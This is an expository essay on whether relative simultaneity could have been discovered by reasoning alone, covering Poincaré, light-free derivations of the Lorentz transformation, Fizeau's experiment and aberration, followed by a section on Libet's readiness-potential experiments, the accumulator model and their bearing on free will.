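In *The Measure of Time*, an 1898 essay that appeared in English in 1913, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked what makes two stretches of time equal. A natural answer is that the same causes take the same time to produce the same effects. Poincaré thought experience might one day contradict this. Suppose people in two distant cities light identical fuses at the same moment, and both charges explode at the same moment. The next day they repeat this, and one charge explodes well before the other. The causes seem to be the same, but at least one must have taken a different time to produce its effect than it did the day before.

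This test assumes that people can tell when events in two cities happen together. The editors of Einstein's collected papers, in their notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, quote a later book in which Poincaré denied that we have any direct intuition of this and referred readers to his essay. The historian Peter Galison explains in Edge's *Einstein and Poincaré* that Poincaré's main example was a signal sent down a telegraph line. Surveyors used such signals to compare distant clocks, much as Einstein later used flashes of light.

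Poincaré went further in 1900. Lorentz had introduced a quantity called local time, t′ = t − vx/c², to simplify his equations for bodies moving through the ether. The historian Scott Walter (2014) explains that Poincaré interpreted local time as the time moving clocks show when people set them with light signals, using the rule Einstein later adopted. Poincaré calculated that for two clocks a kilometre apart on the moving Earth, local time and "true" time differ by a third of a billionth of a second. In a lecture in St Louis in September 1904, he stated the relativity principle as a general principle of physics, a point Giacomini (2026) emphasizes in *Henri Poincaré's Saint Louis Lecture of 1904*.

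By then Poincaré had most of the pieces that Einstein would use, but he still distinguished the true time of clocks at rest in the ether from the apparent time of moving clocks. His doubt of 1898 came from reflection rather than a new experiment, but it concerned how anyone knows that distant events are simultaneous. Newton could have shared it and still believed that all observers with perfect clocks and signals would get the same answer.

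### What Einstein took from Hume and Mach

In his reminiscences of 1946, Einstein wrote that reading David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, and Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher, had decisively helped him see that absolute simultaneity was an arbitrary assumption. In a letter of 1915, he had ranked Hume's influence well above Mach's.

Norton (2004), in *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity*, examined what Einstein could have found in Hume's and Mach's books. Hume argued that we get the idea of time from a succession of changing impressions, so it makes no sense to speak of the duration of an object that never changes. Mach argued that when we measure time, we only compare one change with another, such as the swings of a pendulum with the turning of the Earth. But neither discussed whether observers in relative motion agree about which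 distant events are simultaneous.

According to Norton, Hume and Mach gave Einstein the view that a concept represents something real only so far as experience supports it. We can experience two things happening together in one place, but not in two places far apart. The ordinary concept of simultaneity therefore included an untested assumption, that simultaneity is the same for every observer. Mach would have wanted to remove such a concept from physics. Hume was more tolerant, and allowed people to go on speaking of causes even though he thought the idea of a necessary connection came from habit. Einstein kept the word "simultaneous" and redefined it. Norton suggests that this is why Einstein felt closer to Hume, since Mach treated science as an arrangement of sensations and left little room for inventing concepts.

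On the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), Matias Slavov contrasts Norton's account of what Einstein took from Hume with John Stachel's, and combines the two. Stachel argued that Einstein took from Hume the view that space and time themselves consist of relations between things.

On either account, Hume and Mach did not give Einstein a reason to suspect simultaneity in particular. In Norton's reconstruction of the years before 1905, that reason came from Einstein's more than seven years of work on electrodynamics. One of his starting points was that a magnet and a coil of wire in relative motion produce the same current whichever is moving, although the theory of the time explained the two cases differently, depending on which was at rest in the ether. He concluded that rest in the ether has no physical meaning and that the relativity principle should apply to electricity and light as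 well as to mechanics. But James Clerk Maxwell's equations give light a single speed, which seemed to contradict the principle. For years Einstein tried to change the equations so that light would share the motion of its source, as a bullet shares the motion of the gun. He gave up these attempts, and turned to simultaneity only five or six weeks before he finished the paper, after a long conversation with his friend Michele Besso.

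In the 1915 letter, Einstein agreed that positivism, the doctrine that knowledge extends only as far as experience, had suggested relativity "without requiring it". In his 1916 obituary of Mach, he suggested that Mach might have found the theory himself if physicists had been puzzling over the constant speed of light when he was young. Norton cautions that an obituary is likely to be generous. Still, Einstein thought a critical attitude to concepts had not been enough for Mach, who lacked the puzzle from electrodynamics.

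### A derivation without light

A stronger case for thought alone appeared after 1905. In *Some general remarks on the principle of relativity* (1910), Ignatowsky asked which equations for converting measurements between frames are possible if one assumes the relativity principle but nothing about light. Several physicists later rediscovered or simplified his answer. Lévy-Leblond's *One more derivation of the Lorentz transformation* (1976) uses little more than school algebra, and David Mermin's *Relativity without light* (1984) derives the rule for combining speeds directly.

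Suppose a train moves at speed v along a straight track. People beside the track measure distances from a signal post and give each event a position x and a time t. Passengers measure distances from the rear of the train and give the same event a position x′ and a time t′. Both groups start their clocks when the rear of the train passes the post. Lévy-Leblond's argument has four steps.

1. Space and time are uniform, so the interval between two events converts in the same way wherever and whenever they happen. It follows that the equations contain no squares or higher powers of x and t. Since the rear of the train is always at x′ = 0 and at x = vt, they have the form x′ = a(x − vt) and t′ = a(bt − mx), where a, b and m are unknown and depend only on v.
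2. Space is alike in all directions. If both groups count distances the opposite way along the track, v becomes −v and the equations must keep their form. So a and b are the same for v and −v, while m changes sign.
3. By the relativity principle, passengers can regard the train as at rest and the track as moving. The same equations, with the velocity reversed, must therefore convert x′ and t′ back into x and t. This works only if b = 1 and a²(1 − vm) = 1.
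4. Suppose that a second train moves at speed w relative to the first. Converting from the track to the first train and then to the second must be equivalent to a single conversion of the same form. This requires m to be proportional to speed, so that m = Kv, where K is the same number for all speeds.

Putting m = Kv into the last equation of step 3 gives a = 1/√(1 − Kv²). The result is:

x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − Kv²) and t′ = (t − Kvx)/√(1 − Kv²)

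The equations also determine how speeds combine. If a passenger rolls a ball forward at speed u relative to the train, the ball's speed relative to the track is (u + v)/(1 + Kuv).

The argument is less simple in three dimensions. Feigenbaum (2008), in *The Theory Of Relativity*, objects that derivations along a single line hide how much they depend on the assumption about directions, because velocities in different directions do not simply add, and the order in which they are combined matters. Like those derivations, his three-dimensional one uses nothing about light and leaves one constant undetermined. Gannett (2010), in *Nothing but Relativity, Redux*, removes the need for calculus and concludes that Galileo probably had all the mathematics he needed.

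### What K could be

If K is zero, the equations reduce to x′ = x − vt and t′ = t. The passengers and the people by the track then agree on when every event happens, as Newton assumed. If K is 1/c², the second equation shifts a walker's "now" in Andromeda by several days. Any nonzero K makes simultaneity depend on motion, because the term Kvx changes with position.

If K were negative, we could write it as −1/k², where k is a speed. If a train then moved at speed k and a passenger threw a ball forward at 2k, the formula would give the ball a velocity of 3k/(1 − 2), or −3k, so people by the track would see it fly backward. Lévy-Leblond rejects negative values because observers could then disagree about the order of any two events in different places, however long the time between them. He requires that at least some pairs of events have the same order for everyone, since otherwise no event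 could cause another. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the uniformity of space and time. Ignatowsky had left the sign of K to be determined by experiment.

Reasoning can therefore give only a conditional answer. Everyone shares one present if K is zero, but not if K is positive. In *Lorentz transformations from the first postulate* (1975), A. R. Lee and T. M. Kalotas likewise derived a limiting speed from the relativity principle alone, but left it to experiment to show that this speed is finite, which means that K is not zero.

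Even the conditional answer depends on assumptions that nobody could have justified without observation. Lévy-Leblond traces the relativity principle to ordinary experience of motion. Speed makes no difference inside a smoothly moving vehicle, but acceleration does, as anyone standing in a braking train can tell. Before Galileo, many educated people thought that speed also made a difference. According to Feigenbaum, Galileo used to bet sailors that a cannonball dropped from the mast of a moving ship would land as close to the mast as it did in port. The sailors expected it to fall behind. The assumption that time is uniform could also have turned out to be false. Lévy-Leblond describes equations for an expanding universe that satisfy his other assumptions but not this one.

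### Light in moving water

Ignatowsky pointed out that any physical effect that depends on K can be used to measure it, and that all such effects should give the same value. The most direct method would be to measure the length of a moving rod, since a positive K makes it shorter, but he thought the effect was too small to measure. At 30 kilometres per second, the Earth's orbital speed, a metre rod would be shorter by about five billionths of a metre. He instead used the electric field of a moving charge, which Maxwell's theory describes, and obtained K = 1/c².

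But a suitable measurement had existed since 1851, when the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau sent two beams of light through a pair of tubes in which water flowed at about 7 metres per second. One beam travelled with the current the whole way and the other against it. When the beams recombined, they produced a pattern of bright and dark bands, and any difference between their travel times shifted the pattern.

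Suppose that light moves at speed u through still water, and that the water moves at speed v. Because v is tiny compared with u, the rule for combining speeds gives very nearly

(u + v)/(1 + Kuv) ≈ u + (1 − Ku²)v

So the water should add a fraction 1 − Ku² of its own speed to the light's speed. If K is zero, the fraction is 1, and the light gains the full speed of the water, like a swimmer in a river. If K is negative, the fraction is greater than 1. Light in water travels at about three quarters of c, so if K = 1/c², the fraction is 1 − 9/16, or about 0.44.

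With a fraction of 1, Fizeau would have seen the bands shift by 0.46 of the distance between them. He saw a shift of 0.23, which corresponds to a fraction of about 0.5. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley repeated the experiment more accurately in 1886 and found a fraction of 0.434, with an uncertainty of 0.02. If the rule for combining speeds applies to light, both results exclude zero and negative values of K. K also determines a speed, 1/√K, that is the same for all observers. Fizeau's result gives about 318,000 kilometres per second for this speed, and Michelson and Morley's gives about 299,000, compared with just under 300,000 for light in empty space.

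Fizeau was testing a formula that Augustin Fresnel had proposed in 1818, which assumed that moving water drags part of the ether along with it. He didn't think he had learned anything about time. Fresnel's fraction was 1 − 1/n², where n is the refractive index of water, the factor by which water slows light. Since n = c/u, this is the same fraction that relativity gives. Fresnel had predicted the result 33 years in advance without changing anyone's ideas about time.

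Fizeau's experiment measures K only if someone drifting along with the water would find that light moves through it at the usual speed u, which means the relativity principle has to hold for light as well as for cannonballs. A believer in the ether could deny this, because the ether would be streaming past that person. There was some evidence by 1851 that the principle does hold for light. François Arago had found in 1810 that a prism bends starlight by the same amount whether the Earth is moving toward the star or away from it. Fresnel's formula explains Arago's result too, but water slows different colours by slightly different amounts, so it would have to drag a different quantity of ether for each colour.

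People reasoning only from the records of 1851 could have compared the two explanations. One kept Newton's time and needed an ether that water drags along by a peculiar amount. The other needed no ether, applied the relativity principle to everything, and made the constant K equal to 1/c² within the accuracy of the experiment. They might have preferred the second for its simplicity, so the evidence of 1851 might have been enough in principle. People reasoning only from the records of 1800, which contained neither Arago's result nor Fizeau's, would probably have had no good reason to prefer a positive K to zero.

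### Starlight

Stellar aberration seems to be a counterexample to that last claim. In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley discovered that stars shift back and forth by about 20 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) over the year. He attributed this to the Earth's motion. Rain that falls straight down seems to slant toward a runner, and light from a star overhead slants in the same way. The angle is roughly v/c, the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, or about 1 in 10,000.

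Einstein later named stellar aberration and Fizeau's experiment as the two observations that had guided him to relativity. Norton conjectures that this was because relativity explains both effects entirely by differences in judgments of simultaneity. If so, aberration, which had been known since the 1720s, was already evidence about K.

Whether Bradley's measurements of aberration were evidence about simultaneity depends on what light is. If light is a stream of particles, as most physicists still believed in 1800, the slant of starlight is almost the same for every plausible K. The angles predicted by K = 0, which makes simultaneity absolute, and K = 1/c², which makes it relative, differ by about a ten-millionth of an arcsecond. Bradley could measure only to about one arcsecond, so his results could not distinguish between them.

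The result is different if light is a wave. The crest of a wave from a star directly overhead is then like a wide, level sheet coming down. For someone at rest relative to the star, it reaches every part of a flat field at the same time. If K is zero, it also does so for someone on the moving Earth, so the sheet stays level. But for that moving observer the light comes down at a slant, so the wave travels partly sideways along its own crest. For an observer at rest relative to the star, a wave in empty space moves at right angles to its crest. If the relativity principle holds for light, the same must be true for the moving observer, so the crest has to tilt by v/c.

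The crest can tilt only if it reaches different parts of the field at different times. According to the equations, arrivals that are simultaneous for the first observer are about Kvx apart in time for the second, where x is the distance between them in the direction of motion. In that time the crest falls a distance cKvx, so its tilt is cKv. Setting this equal to v/c gives K = 1/c², the same value that the moving water gave.

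This makes 1800 a closer case than it first appears. The records of that year included aberration, Galileo's relativity principle and the wave theory of light that Christiaan Huygens had published in 1690. They also included Newton's measurements of the coloured rings between a lens and flat glass, from which Thomas Young calculated the wavelengths of light in 1801. Patient deliberators could have worked out that K = 1/c² if light is a wave and obeys the relativity principle. But they would have had much weaker evidence that light is a wave than Young and Fresnel provided over the next two decades, and almost no evidence that it obeys the relativity principle before Arago's experiment. If aberration counts as evidence for K, the necessary records existed by about 1820, some thirty years before Fizeau's experiment.

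### Why nobody did it before 1905

Physicists now teach the derivation to undergraduates. Yakovenko's *Derivation of the Lorentz Transformation*, a lecture note for courses at the University of Maryland, sets it out. If the mathematics is so easy and the observations were so old, we need to explain why the discovery took so long.

One reason is that nobody needed a second set of equations. Newton's mechanics worked very well, and setting K to zero makes everything simpler. Gannett thinks that if Galileo had found the equations, he would have applied Occam's razor, the rule of not making a theory more complicated than the evidence requires, and discarded them as a mathematical curiosity. Physicists had no reason to look for an alternative until they had problems explaining electricity and light. Even then, most of them tried to repair the theory of the ether.

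Another reason is that the assumption about time was hard to notice. In his reminiscences, Einstein described the absolute character of simultaneity as an axiom "rooted unrecognized in the unconscious". In 1936, he had offered the explanation that light crosses a room or a valley so quickly that we don't distinguish seeing two events at the same time from their happening at the same time. If light moved at walking pace, everyone would routinely make that distinction, and philosophers would have argued about distant simultaneity since antiquity.

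Minkowski, who had taught Einstein mathematics, thought that mathematicians had missed an opportunity. The Net Advance of Physics' *Space and Time* reproduces part of his 1908 lecture with a commentary. The relativistic equations reduce to Newton's when c becomes infinitely large, and Minkowski considered the version with a finite c more mathematically intelligible. He suggested that a mathematician could therefore easily have guessed, by free imagination, that nature follows the finite version, but he admitted that none had. His suggestion may owe something to hindsight. Walter (2014) reports that Minkowski's notes and publications give a different picture of how he arrived at space-time, in which the theory of transformation groups played no direct part.

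Ignatowsky had the benefit of hindsight too. Lorentz and Einstein had already published the Lorentz transformations, which allowed him to ask whether they are the only ones that satisfy the relativity principle. A derivation is much easier to find when its result is already known. People failed to find the equations for nearly three centuries. A far longer deliberation might still have succeeded, but the failure suggests that the difficulty was in thinking of the question, which is a general problem for reasoning about unconceived alternatives.

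### Geometry without experiments

Mathematicians did succeed by thought alone in a similar case. Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that space is the form in which human beings perceive things outside themselves. He concluded that the theorems of Euclid's geometry must hold for everything we perceive, and that we know this without observation. About fifty years later, Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia and János Bolyai in Hungary each published a geometry in which some of those theorems are false. In their geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that this geometry contains no contradiction unless Euclid's does.

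Lobachevsky and Bolyai needed no experiment to discover non-Euclidean geometry, but they did have Euclid's written list of assumptions. One of these, the parallel postulate, implies that, given a straight line and a point beside it, exactly one line in their plane passes through the point and never meets the first. The postulate had seemed less obvious than the others since ancient times, and mathematicians had spent centuries trying to prove it. Lobachevsky and Bolyai made their discovery by denying it. Before 1905, no comparable list of assumptions about time included the claim that all observers agree about which events are simultaneous, so nobody had tried to prove that claim and failed.

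Reasoning in geometry also led to a family of possibilities with an unknown constant. In a space of constant curvature, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees plus a constant times the triangle's area. The constant is zero in Euclid's geometry, negative in Lobachevsky's, and positive in a geometry like that of a sphere's surface. As with K, we can derive the whole family by reasoning, but not the value for the space we live in. Lobachevsky knew this and looked for a difference from Euclid in astronomers' measurements of the stars, but any difference was too small to detect.

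Poincaré, by contrast, held that no measurement could force anyone to give up Euclid's geometry, because one could always change the laws of physics instead. He expected that people would always find Euclid more convenient. Walter, in *The non-Euclidean style of Minkowskian relativity*, found no geometer who agreed with Poincaré's extreme position. David Hilbert, Jacques Hadamard and many others thought that measurement could, in principle, determine the geometry of space.

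In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave physicists a reason to choose a geometry other than Euclid's. According to the theory, the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and half of that comes from the curvature of space. British astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 and got results close to Einstein's figure. Some of Kant's defenders reply that he was describing space as people perceive or imagine it, and never claimed that other geometries were self-contradictory. That defence may save part of his theory of perception, but it gives up the claim that we can know the geometry of the space between the stars without measuring it.

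## Did neuroscience show that the brain decides before we do?

Philosophers argued about free will for more than two thousand years before anyone recorded activity in a human brain. Much of the argument concerned determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Incompatibilists hold that nobody could choose freely in such a world. Some of them, known as libertarians, conclude that some choices have no determining causes, while others conclude that there is no free will. Compatibilists hold that people can choose freely even if prior causes determine every choice. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought that people act freely when they do what they want and nothing forces or prevents them. Later compatibilists usually add that a free agent must be able to recognize and respond to reasons. On this view, a woman who accepts a job after comparing the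 salary with the commute chooses freely, and someone who signs a contract at gunpoint does not, even if causes from before they were born determined what both would do.

Most people on both sides assumed that a conscious decision to move helps cause the movement. In 1983 Benjamin Libet, a neuroscientist in San Francisco, published an experiment that seemed to cast doubt on this.

### Libet's clock

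Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential in 1965. It is a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. Other brain activity hides it in any single recording, so researchers record dozens of movements, line up the recordings at the moment each movement starts, and average them.

Libet (1999) later explained that he had wanted to test the traditional view of free will, on which a conscious intention should appear before the readiness potential, or just as it begins, and command the brain to act. But it seemed unlikely to him that people are aware of intending a movement half a second before they make it.

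Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, studied six students, but the results come from five because one student's recordings were too poor for most purposes. Each student watched a spot of light move round a dial like the second hand of a clock, but with each turn taking 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. The researchers usually told the students to let the urge to move come by itself, without planning. A few seconds after each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. The researchers averaged 40 movements at a time.

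The readiness potential typically began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active when the students reported no planning, and about a second before when they had planned some of the movements. On average, they reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In a control task, the students used the same clock to time a faint pulse on the back of the hand, and on average they placed it about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this error puts the urge at about 150 milliseconds before the movement. So even without planning, brain activity started to build up at least a third of a second before the students were aware of wanting to move.

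Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. They didn't extend this to actions that follow conscious deliberation. They also thought that a person could consciously veto a movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it, since the students reported sometimes feeling an urge and suppressing it. Critics have replied that the decision to veto may begin unconsciously too.

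Later experiments have confirmed the order of events but raised doubts about what the students' reports measured. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 analysis of almost 40 experiments like Libet's. On average, the readiness potential began 479 milliseconds before the reported intention, although only six published studies had measured this interval.

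Some other experiments that Triggiani and colleagues review show that events after a movement can change when people think they intended it. William Banks and Eve Isham gave participants a button that they could not feel click, and played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after each press. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press. When other participants watched their own hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds, the time they reported moved 44 milliseconds later. People can be wrong about why they made a decision, and these results suggest that they also work out when they made it partly in retrospect.

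If the start of the readiness potential caused the awareness of wanting to move, an earlier start should go with earlier awareness. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this in 1999 and found that the readiness potential began later on the trials in which people reported earlier awareness.

### Predicting choices in advance

Two later experiments seemed to strengthen Libet's conclusion by using brain activity to predict what people would do. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The participants pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they liked, while a screen showed a new letter every half-second. They then reported which letter had been showing when they made their choice. A computer program could use activity in two brain regions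 to predict which hand they would choose about seven seconds before the reported choice. Because blood oxygen responds slowly, the researchers estimated that the brain activity itself came up to ten seconds before the choice.

But the program was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A slight leaning toward one hand would be enough to produce this result, even if the person had not yet decided. People who try to choose at random also fall into patterns, such as switching hands too often. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program given only a person's previous choices could predict the next one about as well as a program using brain scans.

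Itzhak Fried and colleagues obtained much higher accuracy in 2011. They recorded single neurons while twelve epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, performed Libet's task. Many neurons in the frontal cortex gradually changed their firing rate before the reported urge. Triggiani and colleagues report that neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in starting movements, indicated an upcoming decision with over 80% accuracy half a second before the patients said they felt the urge. Chance was again 50%, because the program had to distinguish activity shortly before the urge from activity earlier in the same trial.

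All of those trials ended in a movement, so the program was never tested on activity that built up and then died away without one. Predicting movements in real time is harder. One attempt with scalp electrodes, cited in the 2025 Chapman University study described below, predicted movements only about 0.62 seconds in advance on average, with 78% accuracy. If the start of the readiness potential were a decision to move, we would expect a computer to detect it earlier.

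### How random activity can produce a ramp

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposed that the early part of the readiness potential may not be preparation for a particular movement. In this model, a participant in Libet's experiment makes a movement as follows.

1. The participant has agreed to move at some point soon. This raises activity in the brain's motor system part of the way towards the threshold for starting a movement.
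2. The activity also leaks away, and the higher it is, the faster it leaks. It therefore tends to settle at a level somewhat below the threshold.
3. Random fluctuations push the activity up and down around that level.
4. Sooner or later, a fluctuation carries it over the threshold. The brain is then committed to moving, and the movement follows about 150 milliseconds later.

The equation for the model is:

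du = (I − ku)dt + cξ√dt

Here u is the level of activity, du is its change during a short time dt, and I is a constant push from the intention to move soon. The leak is ku, so it increases with u. The last term is random. At each step, ξ is a new number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and c sets the size of the fluctuations.

Schurger and colleagues used I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298, with time in seconds and activity in arbitrary units. The push and the leak balance when u = I/k = 0.22. Without a threshold, u would fluctuate around that level with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 above that level, less than one standard deviation, so an ordinary fluctuation can reach it.

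The table shows one imaginary attempt in steps of a tenth of a second, starting at u = 0.200. The random numbers are 1.2, −0.5, 1.5 and 1.2, each multiplied by c√dt (about 0.032).

| Time (seconds) | Change from push and leak | Random change | New level u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.001 | +0.038 | 0.239 |
| 0.2 | −0.001 | −0.016 | 0.222 |
| 0.3 | 0.000 | +0.047 | 0.269 |
| 0.4 | −0.002 | +0.038 | 0.305 |

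The activity crosses the threshold in the last step, and the participant moves. Nearly all of the change is random. With different draws, the activity could have fallen back to 0.15, and the participant would have kept waiting.

The average of many such attempts still shows a smooth rise before the movement, because researchers include only recordings that end in one. As a simpler example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin, adds a point for heads and subtracts a point for tails, and stops on first reaching 10 points. The last toss must be heads, because it takes the score from 9 to 10. The toss before that must also be heads, because tails could only bring the score to 9 from 10, where the person would already have stopped. Heads are also more common than tails among the few tosses before those. So if we line up many games at their final toss and average the scores, the average climbs towards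 10, even though nothing about the coin changed when the climb began.

To test the model, Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 participants. They chose the values in the equation to match how long people waited before moving. With those values, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in the 14 participants who had a clear one, from three seconds to 150 milliseconds before they moved.

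The researchers then added a task in which a click sometimes interrupted the participants while they were waiting, and they had to press the button as fast as possible. If activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, making the response faster. The recordings fitted this prediction. Before the fastest third of responses, a slow build-up like a readiness potential began well before the click. Participants could not predict the click, so they could not have been preparing for it. The researchers also excluded the 4% of trials in which people reported they had been about to move anyway. Fast responses came no later in the trials than slow ones, so the participants were not simply becoming more ready as time went on.

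On this account, the brain commits to moving only when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is also about when people report the urge to move. Schurger and colleagues concluded that Libet's experiment had given no good reason to think that the brain decides long before the person is aware of the decision. They acknowledged that they had shown only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations, not that it does.

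In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, researchers trained mice to pull a lever for water whenever they wanted, and recorded activity across the whole cortex. They could predict a pull three to five seconds in advance, and concluded that the activity had structure beyond random fluctuations. This suggests that structured activity may influence when a mouse pulls the lever. It doesn't show that the mouse decides three to five seconds early, because the activity could make a pull more likely without settling when it will happen.

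### Choices that matter

In Libet's experiment, nothing depended on when the students moved. In 2019, Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik therefore compared arbitrary choices with important ones. Participants chose between pairs of charities by pressing a left or right button. In some trials, the choice could decide which charity received a real donation of $1,000. In the others, each charity would receive $500 whichever button the participant pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or very weak before the important ones.

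The accumulator model predicts this result. Random neural activity can settle a choice between two buttons when someone has no reason to prefer either, but someone who thinks a cancer charity would use the money better than an opera house has a reason to choose the charity. The experiment shows that the readiness potential, the signal Libet relied on, may be missing from the kind of choice that matters most for moral responsibility. It doesn't show that consciousness starts deliberate choices, since unconscious processes that leave no readiness potential may precede those too.

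In 2023, Dmitry Bredikhin and colleagues at HSE University in Moscow tested the connection between the readiness potential and reported intention. Varying the procedure of Libet's experiment changed when people reported an intention, but the researchers found no direct link between the reported time and the start of the readiness potential. This makes it hard to put the two on a single timeline and infer that the earlier one produced the later.

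Researchers at Chapman University in California tried to avoid using the clock. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to press a key whenever they felt like it after about three seconds. In some trials, a tone sounded before they pressed it, and they had to hold back the movement and report whether they had already been preparing to make it. The researchers analysed recordings from the 20 students who had a visible readiness potential.

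After 27% of the tones, the students said they had been preparing to move. After 40% they said they had not, and after 9% they were unsure. After the remaining 24%, they pressed the key anyway because they could not stop in time. The readiness potential was visible before these key presses, but brain activity before the other tones was much the same whether or not the students said they had been preparing. The researchers calculated that the data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

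Some earlier experiments of this kind found a readiness potential when people reported preparing to move. Gavenas and colleagues think these experiments included movements that were already too late to stop. When they combined the reports of preparation in their own data with the cases where people failed to stop, they found a similar build-up. So the last part of the readiness potential may be connected with awareness of a coming movement, but the early part, on which Libet's argument depends, apparently isn't.

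They also compared several models, and the one that best matched their results combined random accumulation with the assumption that people answer by checking whether their brain activity rises or falls just after the tone. But if people base their answers on something unrelated to the readiness potential, all the models fit this result equally well. The experiment is therefore better evidence against Libet's interpretation than for the accumulator model. Another kind of brain activity, a rhythm of 12 to 20 cycles a second over the motor cortex, did differ slightly before the two kinds of answer.

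Another study in 2025 used a brain–machine interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into an action. EPFL's *Primary motor cortex and free will* (2025) summarizes the work, in which a tetraplegic participant used the device to move their own hand. It recorded signals from the primary motor cortex, the area that sends movement commands to the body, and used them to trigger electrical stimulation of the participant's muscles. Neurons in this area fired at about the time the participant reported the intention to move, and the strength of the firing varied from trial to trial with the reported time.

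These results are consistent with a late decision that coincides with awareness. But they come from one person, and recordings elsewhere in the brain can give a different result. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 2022 study of tetraplegic patients with electrodes in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain. Activity there built up over about a second before the attempted movement, and began before the reported intention. On some trials, the movement occurred before the person reported deciding to make it. A decision may not happen at any single point in the brain.

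*The performance of mind*, a January 2026 paper, makes a simpler point about Libet's experiment. The participants had already consciously decided to move their fingers when they agreed to take part. The readiness potential preceded only their awareness of exactly when they would move. A person who decides to get up when a song ends, and then stands without further thought, still gets up because of a conscious decision.

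### From the readiness potential to free will

Haggard and Libet argued that conscious free will is tenable if the intention comes before the readiness potential, but cannot exist if it comes afterwards, because the intention would then be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause. Libet himself allowed that free will could still operate by vetoing an action. If we extend the argument to all actions and leave out the veto, it has the following steps.

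1. When the readiness potential begins, the brain has decided to move.
2. The readiness potential begins before the person is conscious of intending to move.
3. So the brain decides unconsciously, and the conscious intention is an effect of that decision.
4. What is true of these finger movements is true of voluntary actions in general.
5. People act freely only if conscious intentions that are not themselves effects of unconscious brain activity start their actions.
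6. So nobody acts freely.

The accumulator model contradicts the first premise. If it is correct, the readiness potential begins when activity happens to start drifting upward, and a similar drift at another time would have led to no movement. People's ability to stop also counts against the premise. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect readiness potentials and immediately signal participants not to move. The participants could often stop themselves until about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started, so the brain can't be irreversibly committed when the readiness potential begins. But this limit may leave almost no time for Libet's veto if people become aware of the urge only 150 to 200 milliseconds before they move.

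The philosopher Alfred Mele, who co-wrote the review by Triggiani and colleagues, also rejects the first premise, but for a different reason. He distinguishes intending to do something from wanting to do it. Someone may want to go to two parties on the same night, but they form an intention only when they settle on one. Libet's students mostly described their experience as "wanting" or an "urge". The readiness potential might therefore begin with an urge, or with a process that could later produce one, and the intention might come later.

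Mele rejects the fourth premise as well. He compares Libet's participants to a shopper who picks one of several identical jars of peanuts from a shelf. The shopper has no reason to prefer any of them, and would do best to take one without thinking. It doesn't follow that people choose a career or a husband in the same way. The 2019 experiment with charitable donations supports Mele, although choosing a charity in a laboratory is also very different from making such major decisions.

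Compatibilists can accept every experimental result and still reject the fifth premise, because they think a free choice can have earlier causes. Someone's decision to visit a sick friend may result from an upbringing they didn't choose and brain activity they are unaware of. But a compatibilist would count the choice as free if the person made it because they cared about the friend, and would have stayed at home had the friend asked to be left alone. An intention can also have unconscious causes and still cause the action, as Mele agrees, just as a burning fuse causes an explosion even though a flame lit the fuse.

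Saying that the brain decides before we do is also misleading, because it treats the brain as someone else. Unless people are separate from their brains, as dualists believe, a decision that happens in a person's brain is that person's decision. The experiments may still show that people make some decisions before they are aware of making them, which would be a surprising fact about awareness.

Compatibilists can't ignore neuroscience altogether, though. If experiments showed that people's conscious reasoning never influenced what they did, even when they changed careers or kept a difficult promise, most compatibilists would have to conclude that people are much less free than they seem. Some evidence suggests that conscious reasoning does influence action. In 1997 Sheina Orbell, Sarah Hodgkins and Paschal Sheeran studied women who intended to examine their breasts for lumps in the following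 month, and asked some of the women to write down when and where they would do it. All of those who did so carried out the examination, compared with about half of those who had only the general intention. A sceptic who claims that unconscious brain activity during the writing, rather than conscious planning, caused this difference would need evidence that the readiness potential doesn't supply.

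### Scepticism without Libet

Scepticism about free will is older than Libet's experiments, and its best arguments don't depend on them. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do. People act as they do because of the way they are, including their desires, their character and the reasons that convince them. To be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for being that way, which would require having chosen it. But they would have made that choice because of the way they were before, so they would have to be responsible for that too, and so on, back to a first choice that nobody could have made.

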